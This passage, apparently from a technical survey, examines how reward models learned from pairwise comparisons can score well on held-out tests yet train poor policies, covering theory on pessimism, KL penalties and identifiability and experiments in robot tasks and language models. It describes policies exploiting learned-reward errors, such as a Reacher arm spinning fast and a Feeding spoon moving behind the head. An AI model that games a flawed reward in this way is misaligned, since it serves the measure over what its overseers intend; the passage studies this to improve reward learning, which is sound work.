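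*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but the speed of policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the rewards are for the outputs the policy currently produces. The paper measures this spread by the variance of the learned reward over those outputs. As the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

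If two answers are equally likely, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give a variance of 0.0001, while rewards of 1 and 0 give 0.25. Both pairs rank the answers correctly, but the lower bound on training time is about 14 times longer for the first. Rescaling would fix this case, but not a reward that separates only answers the policy hardly ever gives. Low reward variance is a different problem from over-fitting, because the reward may favour the right behaviour and the policy just takes too long to learn it. The two problems could easily look the same after a short training run.

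### A wrong weight that more data does not fix

The problem can arise without the infinite reward of the three-option example. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) constructed a four-action example in which all rewards are bounded. Each action has three known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, but the third feature is always 0, so its weight has no effect. Of the n human comparisons, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2, and one is between actions 2 and 3.

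Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so repeated comparisons between them determine its weight of 0.1 more and more precisely. Only the single comparison of actions 2 and 3 gives information about the first weight. Action 2 is worse by 1, but it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the fit sets the first weight to the largest value the bound on the weights permits, about 1.36 instead of −1.

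| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward after a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The policy picks action 1, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of the best action, action 4. This happens in about 27% of datasets, so the average shortfall is at least 0.27 for any n. The theorem states a looser bound of 0.1. Action 1 appeared in nearly all the comparisons, but its learned reward is still badly wrong because it was always compared with action 2, which shares the wrongly weighted feature. Action 4's learned reward is right, even though it never appeared in a comparison. Counting how often each action appears would therefore be a misleading measure of coverage.

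Yet there is a precise sense in which the weights do converge. Let x be the difference between the features of the two actions in a comparison, and e the vector of errors in the learned weights. The error in the predicted reward gap for that comparison is e·x. The data-weighted norm of e is the root mean square of these errors over all n comparisons:

‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe), where Σ = (1/n) × the sum of xxᵀ over all comparisons.

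Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this norm is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of weights. In the example, the error of 2.36 in the first weight affects one comparison in n, so it contributes 2.36/√n to the norm. This contribution falls from 0.024 at n = 10,000 to 0.0024 at n = 1,000,000, but the policy is equally bad in both cases.

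A held-out test drawn from the same pool as the training comparisons weights errors the same way training does. It measures how well the reward predicts typical comparisons, but the policy's shortfall depends on errors in the reward for whichever actions look best.

### Marking down what the data barely cover

Pessimism is a principle from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset: judge each action by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible. Zhu and colleagues apply it to comparisons by considering every weight vector within a distance f of the fitted one in the data-weighted norm, and taking the worst case for each action. For a single action with features φ, the worst case is

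learned reward − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)).

The vector v is a reference point, needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. It can be the most common feature vector in the data. If the data don't cover every direction, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ makes it invertible. The penalty is smaller when more comparisons provide information about the difference between φ and v.

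With n = 10,000, f = 0.03 and action 3 as the reference point, the penalties are about 3.00 for actions 1 and 2 and 0.03 for action 4. The marked-down rewards of the four actions are −1.54, −1.64, 0 and 0.07, so the policy picks action 4. The value of f is illustrative, and is large enough for the set to contain the true weights when the estimate of the second weight is correct.

In general, as long as the true weights are in the set, the chosen action's true reward is at least its marked-down reward. Its marked-down reward is at least the best action's, because the method chooses the action with the highest marked-down reward. The best action's marked-down reward is below its true reward by at most twice its penalty. The chosen action's true reward therefore falls short of the best action's by at most twice the best action's penalty, or 0.06 in the example. This bound does not depend on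 how well the data cover other actions.

The guarantee therefore needs a coverage condition, which requires the comparisons to provide enough information about the best policy to keep its penalty small. If f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the coverage stays good, the shortfall shrinks at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Without coverage of the best policy, pessimism mostly keeps the agent close to behavior that the comparisons do cover. In the maze, it might have prevented a large reward in an unvisited corner from determining the agent's route, but it couldn't have revealed a route that no trajectory took.

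Pessimism also relies on bounded rewards. In a simulation with 60 comparisons and only one random seed, Zhu and colleagues found that their pessimistic method over-fitted too. They suggest it did so because nothing limited the learned rewards.

### Staying close to the starting policy

For neural networks, the set of plausible rewards is hard to compute. Language-model developers commonly restrain the policy instead with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Zhu and colleagues saw their analysis as a justification for such penalties. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, with this penalty, the fitted reward can be used without marking it down.

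The best policy under the penalty multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(η × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger η means a weaker penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no option's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(η), which limits the damage a wrong reward can do.

In the three-option example with rewards limited to that range, the wrong label raises option 3's reward to 1, just above option 1's. Without a penalty, the policy always picks option 3. With η = 1 and equal starting probabilities, it picks option 1 about 42% of the time, compared with 58% under the true reward.

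The guarantee weakens quickly as η grows. The required number of comparisons is proportional to 6η × exp(2η + 1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. This number is also multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which compares how often the starting policy would produce each pair of options with how often that pair appears in the data. If the starting policy gives every option equal probability and the two options in each comparison are in random order, the coefficient for the three-option dataset is about 445,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that dataset.

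The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier counterexamples, which concern a policy that always takes the option with the highest learned reward. It also measures success under the penalised objective. An agent that must behave very differently from its starting policy, such as a randomly moving agent learning to leave a maze, needs a weak penalty and so gets little protection.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

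A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but can't single one out. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls this set of candidates the feasible set, and proposes a method that is robust to not knowing which candidate is right. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues treat it as harmless if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

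The table lists the changes to a reward that remain undetectable with unlimited data of each kind.

| Data | Undetectable changes |
| --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry choices between trajectory pieces of every kind | New values for impossible steps |
| Bradley-Terry choices between whole trajectories from the starting states | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; new values for steps the agent can't reach |
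| Perfectly consistent choices between pieces of every kind | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero; new values for impossible steps |
| Consistent choices between random mixtures of whole trajectories | Potential shaping as above; multiplying by a positive number; new values for steps the agent can't reach |

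Only perfectly consistent choices between pieces can leave the best policy uncertain. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, and a risky one earns 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it averages 1.5. Changing the reward of 3 to 1.5 keeps all three outcomes in the same order, so a perfectly consistent person would make the same choices. But the risky action now averages 0.75, so the safe one looks better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of choices distinguishes the two rewards, because a person would choose the best outcome over the safe one 88% of the time if it is worth 3, and 62% if it is worth 1.5.

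This depends on noise of exactly the assumed kind. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption by allowing people to give some pairs more attention than others, and to have a default choice that does not reflect their considered preferences. If someone picks an option 73% of the time, the reward gap could be 1 if they give the choice full attention, 2 if they give it half, or 0 if they pick that option out of habit. The paper proves that any reward can fit the data if the defaults are free to vary. If there are no defaults but attention varies, we can learn only which option in each pair is better, so the problem with the risky action returns. More comparisons of the same kind can't resolve this.

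### Why a small set leaves much more open

Having few comparisons also leaves the reward ambiguous for a simpler reason. Suppose a reward consists of d separate unknown numbers. Each comparison depends on only one weighted sum of them, as the corridor comparison did, so the reward can change in at least d − n independent directions without affecting any prediction on n comparisons. If the reward has a separate value for each of the maze's 10,000 combinations of position and action, 200 comparisons leave at least 9,800 such directions. Potential shaping accounts for at most 2,500 of them, one for each position.

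The delivery grid had only six numbers to learn, so even 18 varied comparisons could constrain every combination of them, though not precisely. But variety matters as well as quantity, since the first 1,437 choices there still didn't determine a constant added to the reward for every move.

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, turned this into an exact condition for rewards built from known features. For every pair of actions available in the same state, the difference in features must be a combination of differences that occur in the comparisons. If it isn't, there are two possible rewards, and no algorithm can bring the error to zero on both, even with unlimited data.

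If the condition holds and the proportions of comparisons stay fixed, the algorithm's expected shortfall eventually falls exponentially, as exp(−n/(CH)), where C is a constant and H measures how hard the problem is. H is large if another action is nearly as good as the best one, or if the comparisons needed to tell them apart are rare.

The four-action example satisfies Chen and Tan's condition, but its shortfall never falls because the informative comparison makes up a shrinking share of the data. With one such comparison among n, H grows in proportion to n, so n/H stays near 1. If that comparison made up 1% of the data instead, H would stay near 100 and the shortfall would approach zero as n grew. Collecting more data therefore helps if the proportions stay the same, but not if it only adds copies of the common comparison.

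### When the model cannot represent the true reward

All the guarantees above assume that some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward, or comes close. If none does, the model is misspecified, and the fit depends on which comparisons people made. Suppose the true reward rises with a quantity x until x = 1 and then falls, but the model is linear in x and every comparison lies between x = 0 and x = 0.5. Any amount of data gives an upward slope, so the policy raises x as far as possible.

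Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model that best fits the first policy's outputs is usually not the best fit for a later policy's outputs. Optimizing a misspecified reward model can therefore fail to produce the optimal policy, even with unlimited comparisons and policy training. Accuracy on the original comparisons would not show this.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a similar problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In its three-option example, also with unlimited data, the policy can move in the right direction, the wrong direction or not at all, depending on how often each pair is compared. Covering every option is therefore not enough when the model is misspecified.

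### From these theorems to neural networks

In the three-option theorem, each option has a separate reward, and the four-action theorem uses known, fixed features. In a language model, the features would be the inputs to the last layer, which usually change during training because the earlier layers are trained too. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the bound then includes a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave open how to remove this term.

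The counterexamples are also worst cases, so they prove that low error on typical comparisons can't guarantee a good policy, but not how often the policy will be bad. A neural network treats a rarely compared option like others it represents similarly, rather than leaving its value at the starting point or sending it to infinity independently of the others. This can help, as it did when all brick squares shared one value in the delivery grid, or it can spread a mistake, as it did when the shared feature carried an error from action 2 to action 1. Only experiments can show which happens with a given network and dataset.

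In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the error due to the reward model depends on its training error and on a coverage coefficient for the policy. More comparisons can reduce the training error, and comparisons closer to what the policy does can improve the coverage. But the analysis gives no rule for how many comparisons to collect.

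## Experiments with simulated labels: test accuracy against policy quality

To find out how often a low test error goes with a bad policy, researchers need many datasets, many trained policies and a score for each policy. Human labels are expensive, and they don't provide a formula for scoring new behaviour. Many researchers therefore simulate the labels. They choose a known reward function as the true reward, and a program picks the trajectory with the higher true return from each pair. The reward model learns only from these choices. The researchers then train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true reward.

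Simulation also lets researchers add one fault at a time, such as a fixed share of wrong labels. But the simulated person's preferences match the true reward exactly. Gao and colleagues, who simulated labels for language models in 2022, warn that simulation therefore leaves out failures in which real people's choices don't match what they want.

### Robot tasks with 780 to 52,326 comparisons

In 2022, Tien and colleagues were the first to study reward misidentification systematically. They focused on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They also tested HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs forward, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft lands between two flags.

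They first trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get trajectories of varying quality, they made the expert act at random on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps. They then compared every pair among 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The test set consisted of all 1,770 pairs among 60 other trajectories.

The smallest set, with 780 labels, contains less information than its size suggests because the simulated choices are perfectly consistent. A sorting program can rank the 40 trajectories with fewer than 180 comparisons, and the other 600 or so labels follow from that ranking.

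The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Its training stopped when the validation loss no longer improved. Each policy then trained on the learned reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
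| Reacher | 780 | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 0.962 | 0.053 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 780 | 0.891 | 0.057 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 0.960 | 0.437 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 0.869 | 0.000 | 0.970 |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 0.918 | 0.003 | 0.970 |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |
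| HalfCheetah | 780 | 0.971 (validation) | 0.397 | 0.860 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,140 | 0.993 (validation) | 0.647 | 0.860 |
| HalfCheetah | 52,326 | 0.997 (validation) | 0.330 | 0.860 |

As in the maze, a low success rate could also result from poor policy training. Tien and colleagues checked for this by comparing the learned returns of a policy trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward. If the first policy succeeds less often but has the higher learned return, the problem is the learned reward, not policy training. The first policy had the higher learned return in Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching at every dataset size.

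### Which failures more data fixed

In HalfCheetah, more data led the learned reward to rank the good policy above the bad one. With 780 comparisons, the bad policy had a learned return of 1,608 and the good one 1,101. With 7,140, the two returns were about equal, and with 52,326, the good policy had 816 and the bad one 191. The low success rate of 0.330 with the largest set was therefore mostly a failure of policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement in the reward to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs.

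Feeding improved greatly with more data but stayed well below the 0.990 success rate of the policy trained on the true reward. Reacher and Itch Scratching hardly improved. In Reacher, the true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest set to −42.7 with the largest, while held-out accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.966. With three seeds, the difference between success rates of 0.04 and 0.10 means little, but both are far below 0.827. The study gives no success rate for Lunar Lander, but its true return was −5,496 with the smallest set and −747 with the largest, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward.

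By the definitions used here, HalfCheetah with 780 comparisons is a case of reward over-fitting, and Reacher is a case of reward misidentification, which persisted even with 67 times as many comparisons. Test accuracy with 780 comparisons was above 0.93 in both, so it did not distinguish between the two problems.

The accuracies are high partly because the test was easy. If each of the six levels of randomness supplied ten of the 60 test trajectories, 85% of the test pairs combined two different levels. Recognising which robot moved more randomly would then be enough to get most of the pairs right. Late in training, a policy has to choose between several competent ways of moving, which is harder.

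### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the main error was in one input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis. This position, y, is negative in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and positive towards the back of the head. The true reward penalises distance in three dimensions, which along this axis alone amounts to −|y|, but the learned reward behaved more like +y.

The formulas −|y| and +y give the same values in front of the face. A spoon 0.3 units in front of the mouth gets −0.3 from both, and a spoon at the mouth gets 0. But 0.3 units behind the mouth, −|y| is −0.3 and +y is 0.3. Comparisons between trajectories that stay in front of the face can't distinguish the formulas, however many comparisons there are. Most trajectories in the data approached from the front, so the few states behind the mouth had little influence on the fit.

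The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. With the largest dataset, its average learned return was 277, compared with 124 for the policy that actually fed the person.

Tien and colleagues found the error with a saliency map, which shows how much the learned reward would change if each input increased slightly at each step of a trajectory. For a correct reward, the value for y should switch from positive to negative as the spoon passes the mouth, but it stayed positive and nearly constant throughout. The larger datasets may have helped in this task because they contained more trajectories that went past the mouth.

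### Irrelevant inputs, hidden inputs and noise

The Reacher policy failed for a different reason. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints, but the reward model's inputs also included joint angles and rotation speeds. In the training data, fast rotation coincided with slightly higher reward, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The trained policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. If the weight were 0.1 and speeds in the comparisons reached 2, rotation would add at most 0.2 to the reward, too little to change many predictions, but at a speed of 50 it would add 5.

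Removing all the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy, and the more of them remained, the worse the policy was. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the model misused a relevant input, the spoon's position.

Hiding relevant inputs was also harmful. When the inputs about the food were missing in Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 4% of the time. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same inputs missing succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn the right goal without observing the food.

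With all relevant inputs available, the learned reward in this experiment led to a success rate of 0.973, whereas the rate for Feeding in the main results is 0.603. The paper does not explain the difference. It might be due to a larger reward model, since larger networks helped in Feeding with the largest dataset. If so, some of the misidentification that seems incurable in the main results came from using too small a network.

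In Itch Scratching, the reward model's inputs contained all the necessary information, but the rule for what counts as a scratch was complicated. The tool must touch the right area, have moved far enough since the last contact and not press too hard. The reward model failed to learn this rule from the separate inputs. When Tien and colleagues added one input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened, the policy improved greatly.

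They also simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller:

- one who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and so sometimes picks the worse trajectory;
- one who gives less weight to the early part of each trajectory;
- one who skips a pair if both trajectories are bad;
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The policies became much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley-Terry and skipping labellers, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The Bradley-Terry labeller got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong, yet collecting more of its labels seemed to make the policy worse. In one comparison, reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had a validation accuracy of 0.985.

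The theoretical benefit of noise described earlier requires unlimited comparisons between trajectory pieces of every kind. These experiments used trajectories from one expert with added randomness, and noise apparently gave the network more chances to rely on accidental patterns.

With only 780 comparisons, larger networks reduced policy quality. Validation accuracy mostly fell too, so the decline was at least partly ordinary over-fitting, which a held-out test can detect. With 52,326 comparisons, larger networks steadily helped in Feeding. In Reacher they helped at first, but the largest network did worse than the smallest.

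### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in 2020. It measures how different two reward functions are without training a policy.

1. Choose the steps on which to compare the rewards. Their distribution is called the coverage distribution.
2. Adjust both rewards so that potential shaping makes no difference.
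3. Compute the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over these steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.707, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

Tien and colleagues computed the distance between learned and true rewards separately for the steps in the comparisons and the steps that occur during policy training. The correlations in brackets in the table are derived from these distances.

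| Learned reward | Distance on comparison data | Distance on policy-training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Feeding, Bradley-Terry labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, all relevant inputs | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Feeding, food inputs missing | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

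The larger network looked slightly better than the smaller one on the comparison data, but its reward had no correlation with the true reward on the steps that the policy visited. Anyone who measured the distance only on the comparison data would have picked the wrong network.

Noisy labels produced the same reversal, though the differences are small. On the policy's own steps, the reward learned from noisy labels had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, yet noise caused a large loss of performance in this version of Feeding. The average correlation can be high even when the rewards for a few steps are badly wrong, and training pushes the policy toward those steps if their rewards are too high. When the food inputs were missing, the comparison data were enough to reveal the bad reward. EPIC requires the true reward, so it can explain failures in simulations but can't detect them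 in practice.

Distribution shift is easier to measure because it does not require the true reward. Tien and colleagues took 50 trajectories from the comparison data and 50 from the trained policy, and trained a classifier to tell their steps apart. They used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence in both directions and added the two. In Feeding, the total was 4.7 with all relevant inputs. It rose to 13.2 when the labels were noisy and to 45.7 when the food inputs were missing. In Itch Scratching, the total was 8.6 with the scratch indicator and 15.6 without it.

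However, a large shift did not always go with a bad reward. With the largest Reacher dataset, noise slightly reduced the shift, from 7.4 to 6.7. The measure also suited these experiments unusually well because the comparisons included expert trajectories, so a good policy could stay close to the data. In the maze study by Ward and colleagues, the fixed dataset contained only random trajectories, so even a perfect policy would have looked very different from the data.

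### Accuracy and policy quality in language models

Language-model studies usually use another reward model in place of the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 105,000 comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of true and learned rewards.

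They scored each policy by

Policy quality is the policy's gain in true reward over the starting policy, divided by the gain over the same starting policy of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

A score of 1 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a negative score means training made the policy worse. The experiments used two methods to optimise against each reward. Best-of-n sampling keeps the answer with the highest learned reward out of n (here up to 1,280). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without a KL penalty.

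The Spearman coefficient measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The coefficient between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. A separate analysis in the same paper gives only 0.48 for PPO, also without a KL penalty. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but policies from equally accurate models differed widely in quality.

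Wen and colleagues compared these results with a simple model of error, in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. In this model, when a policy raises the learned reward by some amount, the true reward rises by a fixed fraction of that amount. They calculated the relationship between accuracy and this fraction numerically, but it has a simple form:

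fraction = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)).

An accuracy of 0.75 means that 50% of the gain in learned reward is real, and an accuracy of 0.90 means that 90% is. For Reacher, the accuracy of 0.966 would imply 99%. This relation fails badly when errors are systematic and the policy can exploit them, as with the spinning arm. Wen and colleagues also found outliers in their own data. As optimisation continued, the true reward stayed steady for some learned rewards and clearly declined for others of similar accuracy.

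How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on which answers the test compared. Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when each test pair combined a very good answer with a middling one, and for best-of-n sampling when each pair combined a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more, so errors among the best answers matter more. Taking the test answers from the same language model that they later optimised did not consistently improve the predictions.

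One of their additional experiments is closer to the problem of scarce comparisons. They divided the training data into ten parts and trained the first reward model on one part, the second on two parts, and so on. Accuracy predicted policy quality less well among these models than among models of different sizes. Even the smallest dataset had more than 10,000 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well accuracy predicts policy quality with a few hundred.

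### How many comparisons a language reward model needs

Gao and colleagues tested smaller numbers of comparisons. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on varying amounts of this data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and optimising against them produced little gain in true reward. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less over-optimisation.

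Gao and colleagues checked whether the small datasets simply gave the network too few training steps. Going through the same data four times instead of once did not change the true reward at all, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention other internal results that contradict this.

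This failure is easier to detect than the ones in the robot tasks, because a reward model that performs at chance on held-out comparisons is obviously unfit for use. In Reacher, a reward model trained on 780 comparisons reached an accuracy of 0.939 but produced a useless policy. The robot comparisons were probably easier because the trajectories differed so much in quality, whereas Gao and colleagues compared answers that a single policy gave to the same prompt.

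More recent reward models may not have such a threshold. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them for best-of-n sampling from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the highest true reward at any n closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of labeled pairs and a and b are constants.

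The fit explained 99.2% of the variation across ten datasets. About three of these had 2,000 comparisons or fewer, so a sudden improvement at 2,000 is unlikely. Newer language models may need fewer comparisons because they represent the quality of an answer better before reward training.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons requires 250 times as many additional labels as going from 600 to 1,200, but improves the true reward about three quarters as much. For the smallest model, however, this curve can't be distinguished from one in log M, which explained 99.0% of the variation in the data.

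Aouad and colleagues derived the curve from a limit on what any learning method can achieve. Suppose that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about any other answer. The best a policy can do is pick the best of the compared answers that fit the current prompt. A second limit comes from K, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Together they give

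average gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that fit a given prompt. With p = 1, 100 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ and 10,000 allow 4.5σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, and it gives errors in the learned reward more influence. Small datasets therefore justify only small changes to the policy. In practice nobody knows p, and a network can generalise from compared answers to similar new ones, so the formula does not provide a usable number.

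The experimental curve also overstates how well small datasets work, because Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best n for each reward model. Someone without the true reward might choose an n well past the peak. The two smallest datasets also differ in their number of prompts, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The set of 600 covered only two prompts, and 600 comparisons spread over many prompts might have given a different result.

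### Scoring a reward with a handful of comparisons

Comparisons can also serve to check a reward function that someone wrote by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient for this purpose. It is based on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings. Let P be the number of comparisons on which the reward agrees with the person and Q the number on which it disagrees. X is the number of pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y the number that are tied only according to the person. The coefficient is

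(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

If the reward agrees with the person on 70 pairs, disagrees on 20 and gives equal returns on the other 10, the coefficient is 50/√(100 × 90) = 0.53. Without ties, the coefficient equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it can't reveal any problem that accuracy misses.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested how many comparisons the coefficient needs. A language model wrote reward functions as code for a racing game, and a vision-language model, which can interpret video, compared the agents trained with them. Ma and colleagues then computed each reward function's coefficient from random subsets of 400 such comparisons. They checked, for pairs of reward functions, whether the one with the higher coefficient had trained the preferred agent.

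The predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons. The system had collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so Ma and colleagues concluded that filtering rewards by this coefficient had probably not helped much. Sampling error partly explains why so many comparisons were needed. If a reward agrees with 75% of choices, the coefficient has a standard error of 0.27 with 10 independent comparisons and 0.09 with 100. Even 100 may be too few, because the coefficient was tested partly on the comparisons used to compute it. The number needed may also differ for people, who agreed with the vision-language model on 74% of pairs and with each other on 79%.

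In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander by hand. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that did not (p = 0.042). Agreement with a few choices can thus help a person choose among simple rewards.

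They also fitted the eight weights directly to 148 choices by one person. With the usual cross-entropy loss, agents landed on the target in 50% of attempts, with a standard error of 0.17 over ten seeds, compared with 100% for the game's own reward. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, a standard error this large is possible only if about half the seeds almost always succeeded and the other half almost always failed. All ten seeds used the same 148 choices, so the outcome depended on the random numbers used in training. Policy training was reliable with the game's own reward, so most of this variation probably came from the learned rewards.

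Lunar Lander had about 18 choices per weight. In the delivery grid, 15 choices per unknown number were sometimes too few, and 30 were always enough.

Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards using a smoothed version of the coefficient as the objective, which limits the influence of any single comparison so that a few choices the model can't fit don't dominate training. Policies trained on these rewards had an average success rate of 70% in Lunar Lander, but the improvement over cross-entropy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

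With neural-network rewards, even thousands of human preference pairs were not enough to match training on the true reward. In Reacher, an average of 9,900 pairs per person led to a true return of −30.6 with cross-entropy and −23.3 with the smoothed coefficient, compared with −3.5 for the true reward. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, 5,700 pairs led to returns of about 1,000 with either method, compared with 2,540 for the true reward. These pairs came from numerical ratings of individual clips, so people made far fewer separate judgements than the number of pairs suggests.

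### Rewards for individual users

Comparisons are especially scarce when a language model has to adapt to one person. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested methods that first learn from many users and then adjust to a new one. New users supplied an average of 14.5, 49 or 100 comparisons each, depending on the dataset.

Training a separate policy for every user would take a lot of compute, so Rezk and colleagues used the learned reward to guide the language model as it generated text. They scored each candidate next token (a word or part of a word) by adding a multiple of the learned reward to the logarithm of the model's usual probability for that token. They then measured how often this combined score was higher for the answer the user preferred, and called the result policy accuracy.

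On a dataset of summaries with 100 comparisons per new user, Kendall's tau between reward accuracy and policy accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. On conversations with 14.5 comparisons per new user, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. These correlations are weak, and they are imprecise because only eight or nine methods had both scores on each dataset.

The conversation results also show that small tests can mislead. A reward model shared by all users had an accuracy of 78% on a subset with one comparison from each of 139 users, but 65% on all the test comparisons from the same users.

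For a more direct test, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter language model write titles for research abstracts and compared them with the original titles using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. The score was 45.96 with a reward that was 85% accurate, 45.97 with one that was 66% accurate, and 45.46 with no reward. The similar scores suggest that these rewards barely influenced the choice of words, and the small gain over no reward may be due to the decoding method itself. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what would happen if a policy trained on these rewards for a long time.

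The results do show the danger of using a reward model to evaluate titles written under its own guidance. One reward model rated the guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 score. Giving the language model eight relevant examples of the user's past choices in the prompt raised ROUGE-1 to 48.90, so those choices contained useful information that guidance from the learned rewards had not provided.

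## Tests that train a new policy on the frozen reward

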